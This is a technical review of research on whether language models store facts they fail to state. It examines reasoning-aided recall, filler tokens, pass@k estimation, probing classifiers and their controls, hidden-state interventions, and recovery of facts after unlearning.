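Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, can override the detail that decides the question. They rule out a preference for famous names, since all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. But they had no access to the training data, so they could not measure the associations directly. Some of the mismatches may also be noise. The counts correspond to one scored answer per question, and a model that recalls a fact unreliably may get it right once and wrong the next time. Scoring eight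 answers per question, as in WikiProfile, would separate chance mismatches from consistent ones.

Three detectors that use hidden states, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, identified errors poorly in the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.66. On the questions where the model knew both facts, the best detector reached 0.73.

### Newer models

The newest models in the WikiProfile study are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and its figure of 95% to 98% describes models released in 2025. A Google Research post from August 2026, also titled *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, still reports the same 13 models. Hu and colleagues tested slightly newer ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not measure encoding. Google Research's *Datasets* page lists WikiProfile, and a full run on a frontier model costs about $500, so others could extend the results cheaply.

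## Whether reasoning before answering recovers missing facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning before answering ("thinking") let models recover many facts they had encoded but not recalled directly. This is puzzling because recalling a fact such as a book's author doesn't require working through steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what the reasoning contributes.

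### The same model with reasoning on and off

The experiments used three models whose reasoning can be switched off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters with reasoning on or off, so it stores the same facts in both modes. The models answered 1,000 difficult questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, on the same four relations as in *Inside-Out*. They answered each question 100 times in each mode.

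The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate for one question, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose two of ten samples are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three samples and 56 ways to choose three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 0.49, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. A question with one correct answer in 100 samples has a pass@1 of 0.01, a pass@10 of 0.10 and a pass@100 of 1.

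Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets. The improvement often grew with k, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at large k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives models access to correct answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers sampled. They used top-p sampling. At a top-p of 0.95, the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the first token of a wrong answer has a probability of 0.96, the model cannot start its answer with any other token, however many samples it produces. Reasoning changes these probabilities from one sample to the next, so the right token may sometimes fall within the cutoff. The cutoff may therefore have excluded some of the "unreachable" answers. The problem is worse for Qwen3-32B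 because the cutoff was stricter without reasoning. The researchers followed its developer's advice and set top-p to 0.95 with reasoning but 0.8 without it. The Gemini 2.5 Flash settings were the same in both modes.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised each pair of curves by averaging the relative gain in pass@k, weighting each value by k, so values of k above 50 carry about three-quarters of the weight. Weaker models gained more on this measure, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. But part of the pattern comes from using relative gains, since five extra percentage points are a 50% gain for a model that starts at 10% and a 10% gain for one that starts at 50%.

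Breaking questions into steps probably doesn't explain the improvement. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. The gain was not clearly larger on the questions labelled complex, though there were too few of these to rule out a moderate difference.

### Filler text in place of reasoning

Reasoning might help simply because it gives the model more tokens to compute with. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Single-answer accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

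Real reasoning scored 0.279 and 0.569, but on only 975 and 961 of the same questions. Whatever the scores on the missing questions, filler achieved at least 60% of real reasoning's gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and at least 75% on EntityQuestions. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage at larger k.

The model consistently did better with full-length filler than with a single "Let me think." in the same reasoning mode, so the number of tokens matters. Some of the rise from 0.206 to 0.262 may still come from the switch to reasoning mode, because training may have made the model better at answering in that mode.

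Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found evidence inside the network that models retrieve facts while processing filler, such as dots, numbers or letters placed between a question and its answer. Adding filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They then paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, and copied the internal values at the dots from the first question into the second. When the model answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in its ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The values at the dots therefore carried information about the particular fact. Since these questions also require addition, better recall may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

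With filler, Gemini's performance on SimpleQA-Verified improved up to about 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards. Gekhman and colleagues did not test why the gains stopped, but one likely reason is that filler doesn't let the model take more steps in sequence. When a model reasons, it can write down an intermediate result and process it again from the first layer. It can't do this with filler, because the filler tokens are the same whatever it computes. More filler allows more computation in parallel, which stops helping once the model has done all it can within its fixed number of layers. This fits Brauer and colleagues' finding that when DeepSeek V3 solved equations with filler, its intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more tokens. The limit on sequential steps doesn't explain the decline at greater lengths, which may occur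 because the model lacks practice with thousands of repetitions of one phrase.

Filler can also affect a model in ways unrelated to extra computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from about 91% to nearly zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it slightly.

### Feeding back related facts

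To test whether the content of the reasoning matters too, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts stated in it. They removed facts that only repeated the question and any that linked it to the gold answer or the model's own answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its own reasoning. Each version had a control with uninformative text of similar length.

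Both versions had considerably higher pass@k than their controls. Providing the facts with reasoning off recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with the facts matched its full performance on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens. The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones.

For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly chose Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its reasoning, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. When they gave it uninformative text instead of those facts, it named the seventh king.

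The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, so some lists may have included the answer as a candidate. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still led to considerably better results than the control.

The stricter filter doesn't remove every hint. Once an answer has appeared in the reasoning, the model may generate facts about it, which can point to the answer without naming it. Using only facts generated before the answer first appeared would avoid this. The control text with reasoning off repeated that the context contained no factual information, which is not quite neutral. A list of true facts about an unrelated subject would better show whether the facts have to be relevant.

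In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write linking facts for a separate, unchanged model and found a similar effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, rose from 32.7% to 40.9%. On three sets of single-step questions, the gains were only 0.8 to 2.4 points. The training reward depended on the format and on whether the second model answered correctly, so it did not discourage linking facts that simply stated the answer. The models also received some retrieved facts, so this is weaker evidence about recall from parameters alone.

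### False facts in the reasoning

A model can also invent facts while it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with web search, and they classed a piece of reasoning as clean if all its facts were correct. They left out reasoning that contained no facts or facts that the search couldn't settle. These are the shares of final answers that were correct:

| Dataset | Clean reasoning | At least one false fact |
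|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared clean and flawed reasoning on the same question, using questions with at least ten samples of each. They fitted a line to the accuracy of flawed reasoning plotted against that of clean reasoning, and its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts are associated with wrong answers even when the difficulty is the same.

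But random error also lowers the slope. If false facts made no difference and the questions' true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an ordinary line fitted with ten clean samples per question would still have a slope of about 0.83, because ten samples give an imprecise estimate of each question's accuracy. More samples would bring the slope closer to 1, but the reported values are weak evidence without a correction for this error.

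A simulated selection method provides better evidence. For each question, the researchers computed the chance of a correct answer from all the samples, from those that stated any facts, and from those that stated only correct facts:

| Samples used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| With facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| With only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

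Every row covers the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains of 3.4 and 2.9 points. These gains are much smaller than the 15- and 39-point gaps in the first table, but the comparison is also different because the "all" group includes the clean samples. The results still don't prove that false facts cause wrong answers, because if the model happens to recall the subject well in one sample, both its facts and its answer may be better. Replacing one true fact with a false one and leaving the rest unchanged would test this directly.

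The selection method also relies on web search to check the facts. A user with web search could usually look up the answer instead.

### Training models to recall facts

Reinforcement learning samples a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers have used it mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used it to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason about trivia questions from TriviaQA. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. Under the lenient measure, another model extracts the answer, which counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

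| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Lenient, before | Lenient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Much of the improvement in exact match came from better formatting. The gains under lenient scoring are more informative. They were 9.9 points on TriviaQA, 4.2 on Natural Questions, and a statistically insignificant 0.6 on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt don't report removing test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, so the TriviaQA gain may include some facts learned during training.

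Training did not clearly improve the reasoning. Its average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often stated the right answer earlier instead of working towards it. For example, the original model attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling immediately. Ma and Hewitt say the trained model sometimes seems to just guess more accurately.

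*Beyond Reasoning* describes similar training without written reasoning. The researchers removed test questions that shared a fact with the training set. Training raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo 2 7B, and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed.

Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions that the models initially got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, and 6% to 13% of those where none were. The models had never trained on these facts, so the training must have changed how they answered questions in general. It may have improved recall, but it may also have taught the models what kind of answer to give.

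The trained models' lead in pass@k narrowed substantially as k approached 256, so the original models could already produce many of the same answers with enough samples. In *Thinking to Recall*, the advantage of reasoning often grew as k rose to 100, which suggests that reasoning does more than make fairly likely answers more likely. However, the two studies mostly used different models and questions. *Thinking to Recall* also stopped at 100 samples, and its gap might narrow with more.

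### Recall, inference or guessing

When a model answers correctly after reasoning, it may have recalled the fact, inferred it from other facts, or made a better or luckier guess.

Guessing affects pass@k most when k is large. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 1 with enough attempts whenever the right answer has any chance of being generated. If 20 years are equally plausible answers to a question, 100 random guesses will include the right one 99% of the time. This falls to 39% with 200 plausible answers and 10% with 1,000. Reasoning can raise pass@100 just by making a model's guesses more varied. When Gekhman and colleagues asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the right answer, with either reasoning or long filler. They attribute this to extra computation, but for a single question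 with so few plausible answers, it could be luck.

The gains in single-answer accuracy are better evidence against lucky guessing, since varying the guesses doesn't by itself make each guess more accurate. The EntityQuestions results are also evidence against it, because the name of a person's spouse or a book's author is hard to guess.

But single-answer accuracy can also rise if a model declines fewer questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, counted right and wrong answers separately on 800 SimpleQA questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out questions the model declined. All values are percentages, with reasoning off and then on:

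| Model | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |

GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so its gain can't come just from answering more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the questions, up from 42%, but its success rate per attempt hardly changed. The extra questions were probably harder, so the steady rate may hide some improvement. Zhao and colleagues told both models to answer only when sure and allowed Gemini only 256 reasoning tokens. Gekhman and colleagues' results for Gemini may depend less on willingness to answer than these do, but pass@k treats refusals and wrong answers alike, so it can't measure how much willingness matters.

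It is hard to rule out that a model inferred an answer while reasoning instead of recalling it. Zhao and colleagues prove that reasoning without outside sources cannot add information about the answer beyond what the model already contains. If a fact is arbitrary, meaning that nothing else stored in the model helps predict it, any reliable gain over guessing must come from a stored trace of that fact. A stranger's birthday is nearly arbitrary, but most facts are more predictable. For example, a person's nationality, profession and period all make some spouses more likely than others. A model can therefore infer the answer to even a one-step question from several related facts.

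The filler experiment rules out inference from written facts, since the filler contains none, but the model could still combine facts in its hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* provides some evidence for recall, because reasoning recovered a larger share of encoded facts than of other facts. A stronger test would also measure the gain from reasoning on the same kinds of question about people and events that the model cannot have seen in training. That gain would have to come from inference or guessing, so the additional gain on facts from the training data would estimate recall. None of these studies made that comparison.

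Reasoning can help a model recall a fact in more than one way. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning often listed candidate answers, and a model may recognise the right one after writing it down. That would use the same ability that lets models correctly judge some answers they can't produce.

### Gaps measured with reasoning off

A model may be able to state a fact even if it answers wrongly with reasoning off. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA more than doubled with reasoning, so comparing its hidden states with its direct answers would count as missing many facts that it can state after reasoning.

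This doesn't overturn the hidden-knowledge result for the three main models in *Inside-Out*, which came out before reasoning of this kind was common. For newer models, though, a probe also has to beat the external score that a model gives an answer after reasoning. A probe that beats P(True) with reasoning off might not beat it with reasoning on.

Reasoning may also recover facts that a probe would have missed, because the model computes new hidden states as it reasons, and the answer may appear only in those. It is still unknown whether the two methods find the same facts, but researchers could test this with Qwen3-32B, which both *Inside-Out* and *Thinking to Recall* used. They could take the questions it gets wrong with reasoning off, check whether a probe ranks the correct answer first, and then switch reasoning on. If reasoning corrected the questions where the probe succeeded more often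 than equally difficult ones where it failed, the two methods would probably be detecting some of the same stored knowledge.

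## What a probe reading and a wrong answer can each show

A probe can identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one because the probe uses information in the hidden states that the model doesn't use when it answers. Suppose the hidden state for each proposed answer had only two numbers, the first reflecting how familiar the answer is and the second how well it fits the question. The wrong answer, "John Smith", has 2 and −1, and the right one, "Anna Berg", has 1 and 3. If the model's output depends only on the first number, it answers "John Smith". A probe trained on correctness learns to use the second number and picks "Anna Berg". Setting the second number to zero would leave the probe unable to tell the two answers apart but wouldn't change the model's answer.

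Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers is a common reference for this distinction between information a probe can read and information a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of it, amnesic probing, in which researchers remove what a probe has found and check whether the model does worse. This work found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match the property's importance to the model.

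### Whether the probe did the learning

A probe's accuracy can also come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

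| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels. But the large network could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

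*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal probe for that task would only memorise each word's label.

Random labels have a different weakness for factual probes. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat guessing on the control task only for words that appeared in its training data. A factual probe tested on unseen people and books would therefore get about 50% of random true-or-false labels right, however powerful it was. The probe in *Inside-Out* would pass such a test, but so would a probe that had only learned to prefer familiar names. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) identifies correlated features of this kind as a general limitation of probes.

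A better control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when copied elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B. A similar control for facts would shuffle the labels among answers that are equally familiar to the model.

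The number of training examples also limits what a probe can learn. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes for correctness on Qwen3-8B reached a useful AUC with only about 128 to 256 labelled answers. So few examples can't teach a probe the answers to thousands of new questions, so most of the relevant information must come from the hidden states. But that information could be about the model's uncertainty, since these probes compared answers to different questions.

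### Uncertainty, error and the right answer

Hidden states can reflect that a model is unsure, that a particular answer is wrong, or what the right answer is, and a probe may detect one of these without the others.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe, KEEN, that predicted from a subject's name alone what share of questions about that subject a model would answer correctly. They gave models the text "This document describes" followed by the name, and averaged the hidden states from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. They used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not seen in training.

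KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Squared, these correlations mean that KEEN accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy and page views for 6% to 10%. Even a perfect probe would fall short of 100%, because five questions measure accuracy only roughly. When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, and its scores for other subjects tended to fall.

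KEEN gives one overall score per subject, so it can't show the answer to a particular question, such as which band a musician played in. The score can still help to interpret a wrong answer, since an error about a subject with a high score is more likely to be an exception. A low score is harder to interpret. KEEN was trained on models' answers, so a model that stored many facts about a subject but could never express them would probably get a low score too.

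In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a false one, for example by adding one to it. A linear probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model configurations. The AUC stayed above 0.91 on types of error absent from the probe's training data, so the probe detected more than the marks of one kind of error. Holding out whole problems changed the AUC by at most 0.003.

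Detecting that a number is false doesn't require having the correct one. The probe also couldn't predict which errors would make the final answer wrong: its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. This last result is limited evidence because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, so there were few correct answers that an error could change.

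To give evidence that a model encodes the right answer, a probe has to pick that answer out of plausible alternatives. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught small models the birth cities of invented people and trained probes to identify which of 12 cities each person was born in, using the model's hidden states on a prompt that mentioned only the person. Kaleem tested the probes on people they had not been trained on, so they could succeed only if the hidden states contained each person's city. Success on this test is stronger evidence than success at ranking candidate answers, because in ranking the model reads the right answer before the probe scores it.

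### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. One method removes the probe's direction w from every hidden state h, so that w·h becomes zero and the rest of h stays the same. If the model depended on that information, its answers should change.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, studied false answers that models gave while playing a role. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. Truth probe readings also shifted towards "true", as if the role had changed what the models believed.

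But removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. If the role had raised the share of false beliefs called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower it to about 57%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The probes thus tracked the false answers closely but captured little of what produced them. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes, so the role may work through truth-related information that these probes missed.

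Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe's direction in Gemma 2 9B after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features in two lists, one by how closely they matched the probe's weights and the other by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists. Removing between 16 and 54 shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

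The contrast was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The changes didn't make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, regardless of which answer was correct.

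A false answer can also persist because it outcompetes the true one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Removing the direction that a linear probe had learned restored the true answer on none of them, while removing the direction for the false answer's token restored the true answer on 11. On those 11 prompts, the true answer may already have been the second most likely answer, which the output probabilities might have shown without a probe.

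The clearest positive result comes from adding a direction instead of removing one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe for correctness on 200 questions and used its direction to push Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered 617 others. Accuracy was 9.1 percentage points higher with the strongest push towards "correct" than with the strongest push towards "incorrect". Random directions and directions at right angles to the probe's had no significant effect, so the result depends on the probe's direction. The gain over the unaltered model may be smaller than 9.1 points, because that figure compares two opposite pushes.

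Adding a direction to a model's activations can show that later layers respond to it, but not that the model normally relies on it. A large enough addition can make the model use information it would otherwise ignore. The same limit applies to KAPPA, an intervention that made models' multiple-choice answers follow a knowledge probe's predictions.

Negative results have limits too, because hidden states may carry the same information in several directions, and a model could still use what remains after researchers remove one. The intervention may also be too weak. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read the truth perfectly from a model that gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, and small pushes along the probe's direction left the count at zero. Since the count couldn't fall, the test could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

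Together these experiments show that some probe directions affect the model's answers and others mostly don't. A probe reading is therefore evidence of what the hidden states contain, but showing why the model answered wrongly also requires an intervention.

### How much a right or wrong answer shows

A right answer to an open question is usually stronger evidence of knowledge than a wrong answer is of ignorance. A model that knows a fact can still give a wrong answer for many reasons, but a model that doesn't know it needs luck to get it right.

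Suppose a model that knows a fact gives the right answer with probability r, and one that doesn't know it guesses correctly with probability g. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, then

P(knows | right) = r / (r + g)

P(knows | wrong) = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + (1 − g))

With r at 0.7, a figure chosen for illustration, the results are:

| Question | Chance of a lucky guess | Knows the fact, after a right answer | Knows the fact, after a wrong answer |
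|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person | 2% | 97% | 23% |
| Choose from four options | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 58% | 38% |

When the question asks for the person's name, a right answer makes it nearly certain that the model encodes the fact, while a wrong answer still leaves almost a one in four chance that it does. On the yes-or-no question, by contrast, a wrong answer shifts the estimate slightly more than a right one does.

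The strength of a wrong answer as evidence depends on r. If a model expressed 98% of the facts it knew, a wrong name would leave only a 2% chance that it knew the right one. Researchers who treat every wrong answer as a missing fact assume that r is close to 1. The recall failures in WikiProfile suggest that this is too high, at least without reasoning.

Two studies measured how often models guess correctly about facts they could not have known. Kaleem asked a model to choose from 12 cities the birthplace of each of 48 invented people it had never read about, and 10% of its choices were right, close to the 8.3% expected by chance. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, invented random birth years and gave a model four options for each. The model had never learned these years, but after training on other people's birth years, it got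 up to 31.2% right, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The difference may be partly luck, because 31.2% was the best result they could obtain and each test set had only 157 questions.

Guesses about real facts usually succeed more often because real facts are less arbitrary. Repeating the question doesn't always expose a guess, since a model that picks the most plausible option will tend to pick it every time. Asking comparable questions about facts the model can't have learned, a control that WikiProfile lacks, would give an estimate of g.

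### Models trained to forget

Researchers can study wrong answers about facts that a model once knew by training it to stop giving the right ones. This training, called unlearning, is usually meant to remove private or dangerous information, but many experiments use ordinary or invented facts. Because researchers first confirm that the model answers correctly, a wrong answer afterwards can't mean that the model never learned the fact, though it may have lost it.

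Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested models after an editing method called ROME had deleted facts from them. They counted a deletion as incomplete if the fact appeared in a list of 20 candidate answers. They recovered 38% of the facts using the models' internals and 29% using only outputs. A defence designed to prevent recovery from the internals reduced the 38% to 2.4%. Lists of 20 candidates will include some right answers by chance, as in the Hits@k experiments, so the 38% is not a direct count of facts that survived. The drop to 2.4% suggests that little of the 38% was due to chance, unless the defence also removed right answers that would have been listed by chance.

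Deeb and Roger tested whether facts remain in a model's parameters even when they are hard to bring out. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then trained it again on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the untrained facts came back, they must still have been stored. The researchers measured this with a recovery rate:

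recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. Guessing raises this rate, since the questions had four options. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the facts had therefore survived, even though the models had stopped giving the right answers.

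The results were different for the invented birth years, which the researchers had to teach the model. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on these, that is little better than the 31.2% scored by a model that had never learned them. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in brief further training are more superficial and easier to erase. Experiments on invented facts may therefore underestimate how much of what a model learned in its original training survives.

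Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone, so Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were present. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of questions correctly. Then they trained it to forget some of those years by changing only the second half, so the layers that stored the facts stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten years and was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten years to 83%.

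Kaleem used a similar design to check which tests can separate a hidden fact from one a model never learned. He tested GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B on the birth cities of 48 invented people. One version of each model never learned the cities. Another learned them and then went through unlearning that left its lower layers unchanged, so those layers still encoded the cities. Kaleem used AUC to measure how well each test distinguished the two versions.

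The models' answers barely distinguished the two versions, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55, or 0.51 to 0.58 for reworded questions. This was partly by design, because Kaleem chose the point in the unlearning at which accuracy had fallen to 15% or less. The reworded questions are the better test, since the choice didn't depend on them. Measures other than answers did much better. Kaleem then applied them to models that had gone through NPO, a standard unlearning method that can change every layer:

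| Measure, compared with a model that never learned the facts | Facts hidden by design | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Best reading of the answer from the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 |
| Improvement after training on other forgotten facts | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

After NPO, the probe detected almost none of the facts in the models. But the models still relearned them faster than a model that had never been taught them, so something about the facts must have remained in their parameters. Kaleem used only one such model for comparison, which makes the relearning test's lower values less certain. Deeb and Roger report the same limitation of probes, which performed poorly on models treated with another method, RMU, although certain prompts could still bring out the information.

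The low values in the last row mean that the unlearned models gave the right answer a lower probability than the never-taught model did. For GPT-2, the never-taught model typically gave the right city a probability of about 1 in 8,000, while one of the models with hidden facts gave it about 1 in 10²⁰. A model would not give the right city such a low probability unless training had taught it to avoid that city. Some of the drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people whom none of the models had learned about, but they fell further for the forgotten cities.

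An extremely low probability for the right answer can therefore be a sign that the model once learned it. This inference requires a matched model that never learned the answer, and training that lowered the answer's probability. It doesn't apply directly to the answers missing from 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out*, because no comparison model exists and nobody trained the models to avoid those answers.

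Stronger methods may find more in the hidden states than a linear probe can. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders to generate whole answers from each layer's hidden states. Across several unlearning methods and benchmarks, it found that the information mostly remained in the hidden states and that unlearning mainly stopped it from affecting the output. However, such a decoder can also learn much more by itself than a linear probe can.

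A measure that works for a whole model may fail for a single fact. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduced an internal measure that helps forecast how much knowledge a model will recover after unlearning, but its predictions for individual facts were near chance. Similarly, a probe that does well on average may still be unreliable on a particular question.

These experiments prove that a model can store a fact and still answer a question about it incorrectly. They can't show how common this is in ordinary use, because the researchers caused the errors deliberately, with training that targeted specific facts.

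### What an evaluator can test with different access

The conclusions an evaluator can draw from a wrong answer depend on their access to the model. An evaluator who sees only the model's output can ask the question many times, reword it, offer answer options, switch reasoning on, or supply the passage that came before the fact in its source. A right answer in any of these tests makes it less likely that the model lacks the fact, after allowing for guesses. If none of them produces a right answer, the fact could still be hidden in the model, as it was in Kaleem's models.

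With output probabilities, an evaluator can compare the right answer's score with those of the wrong ones. Some companies provide probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, which is not enough to score a very improbable answer. With the full weights, an evaluator can train probes, change hidden states and train the model further. Probes should come with a surface-feature baseline and a control for familiar names, and their scores should be on the same scale as the model's accuracy, which they were not in LUMOS.

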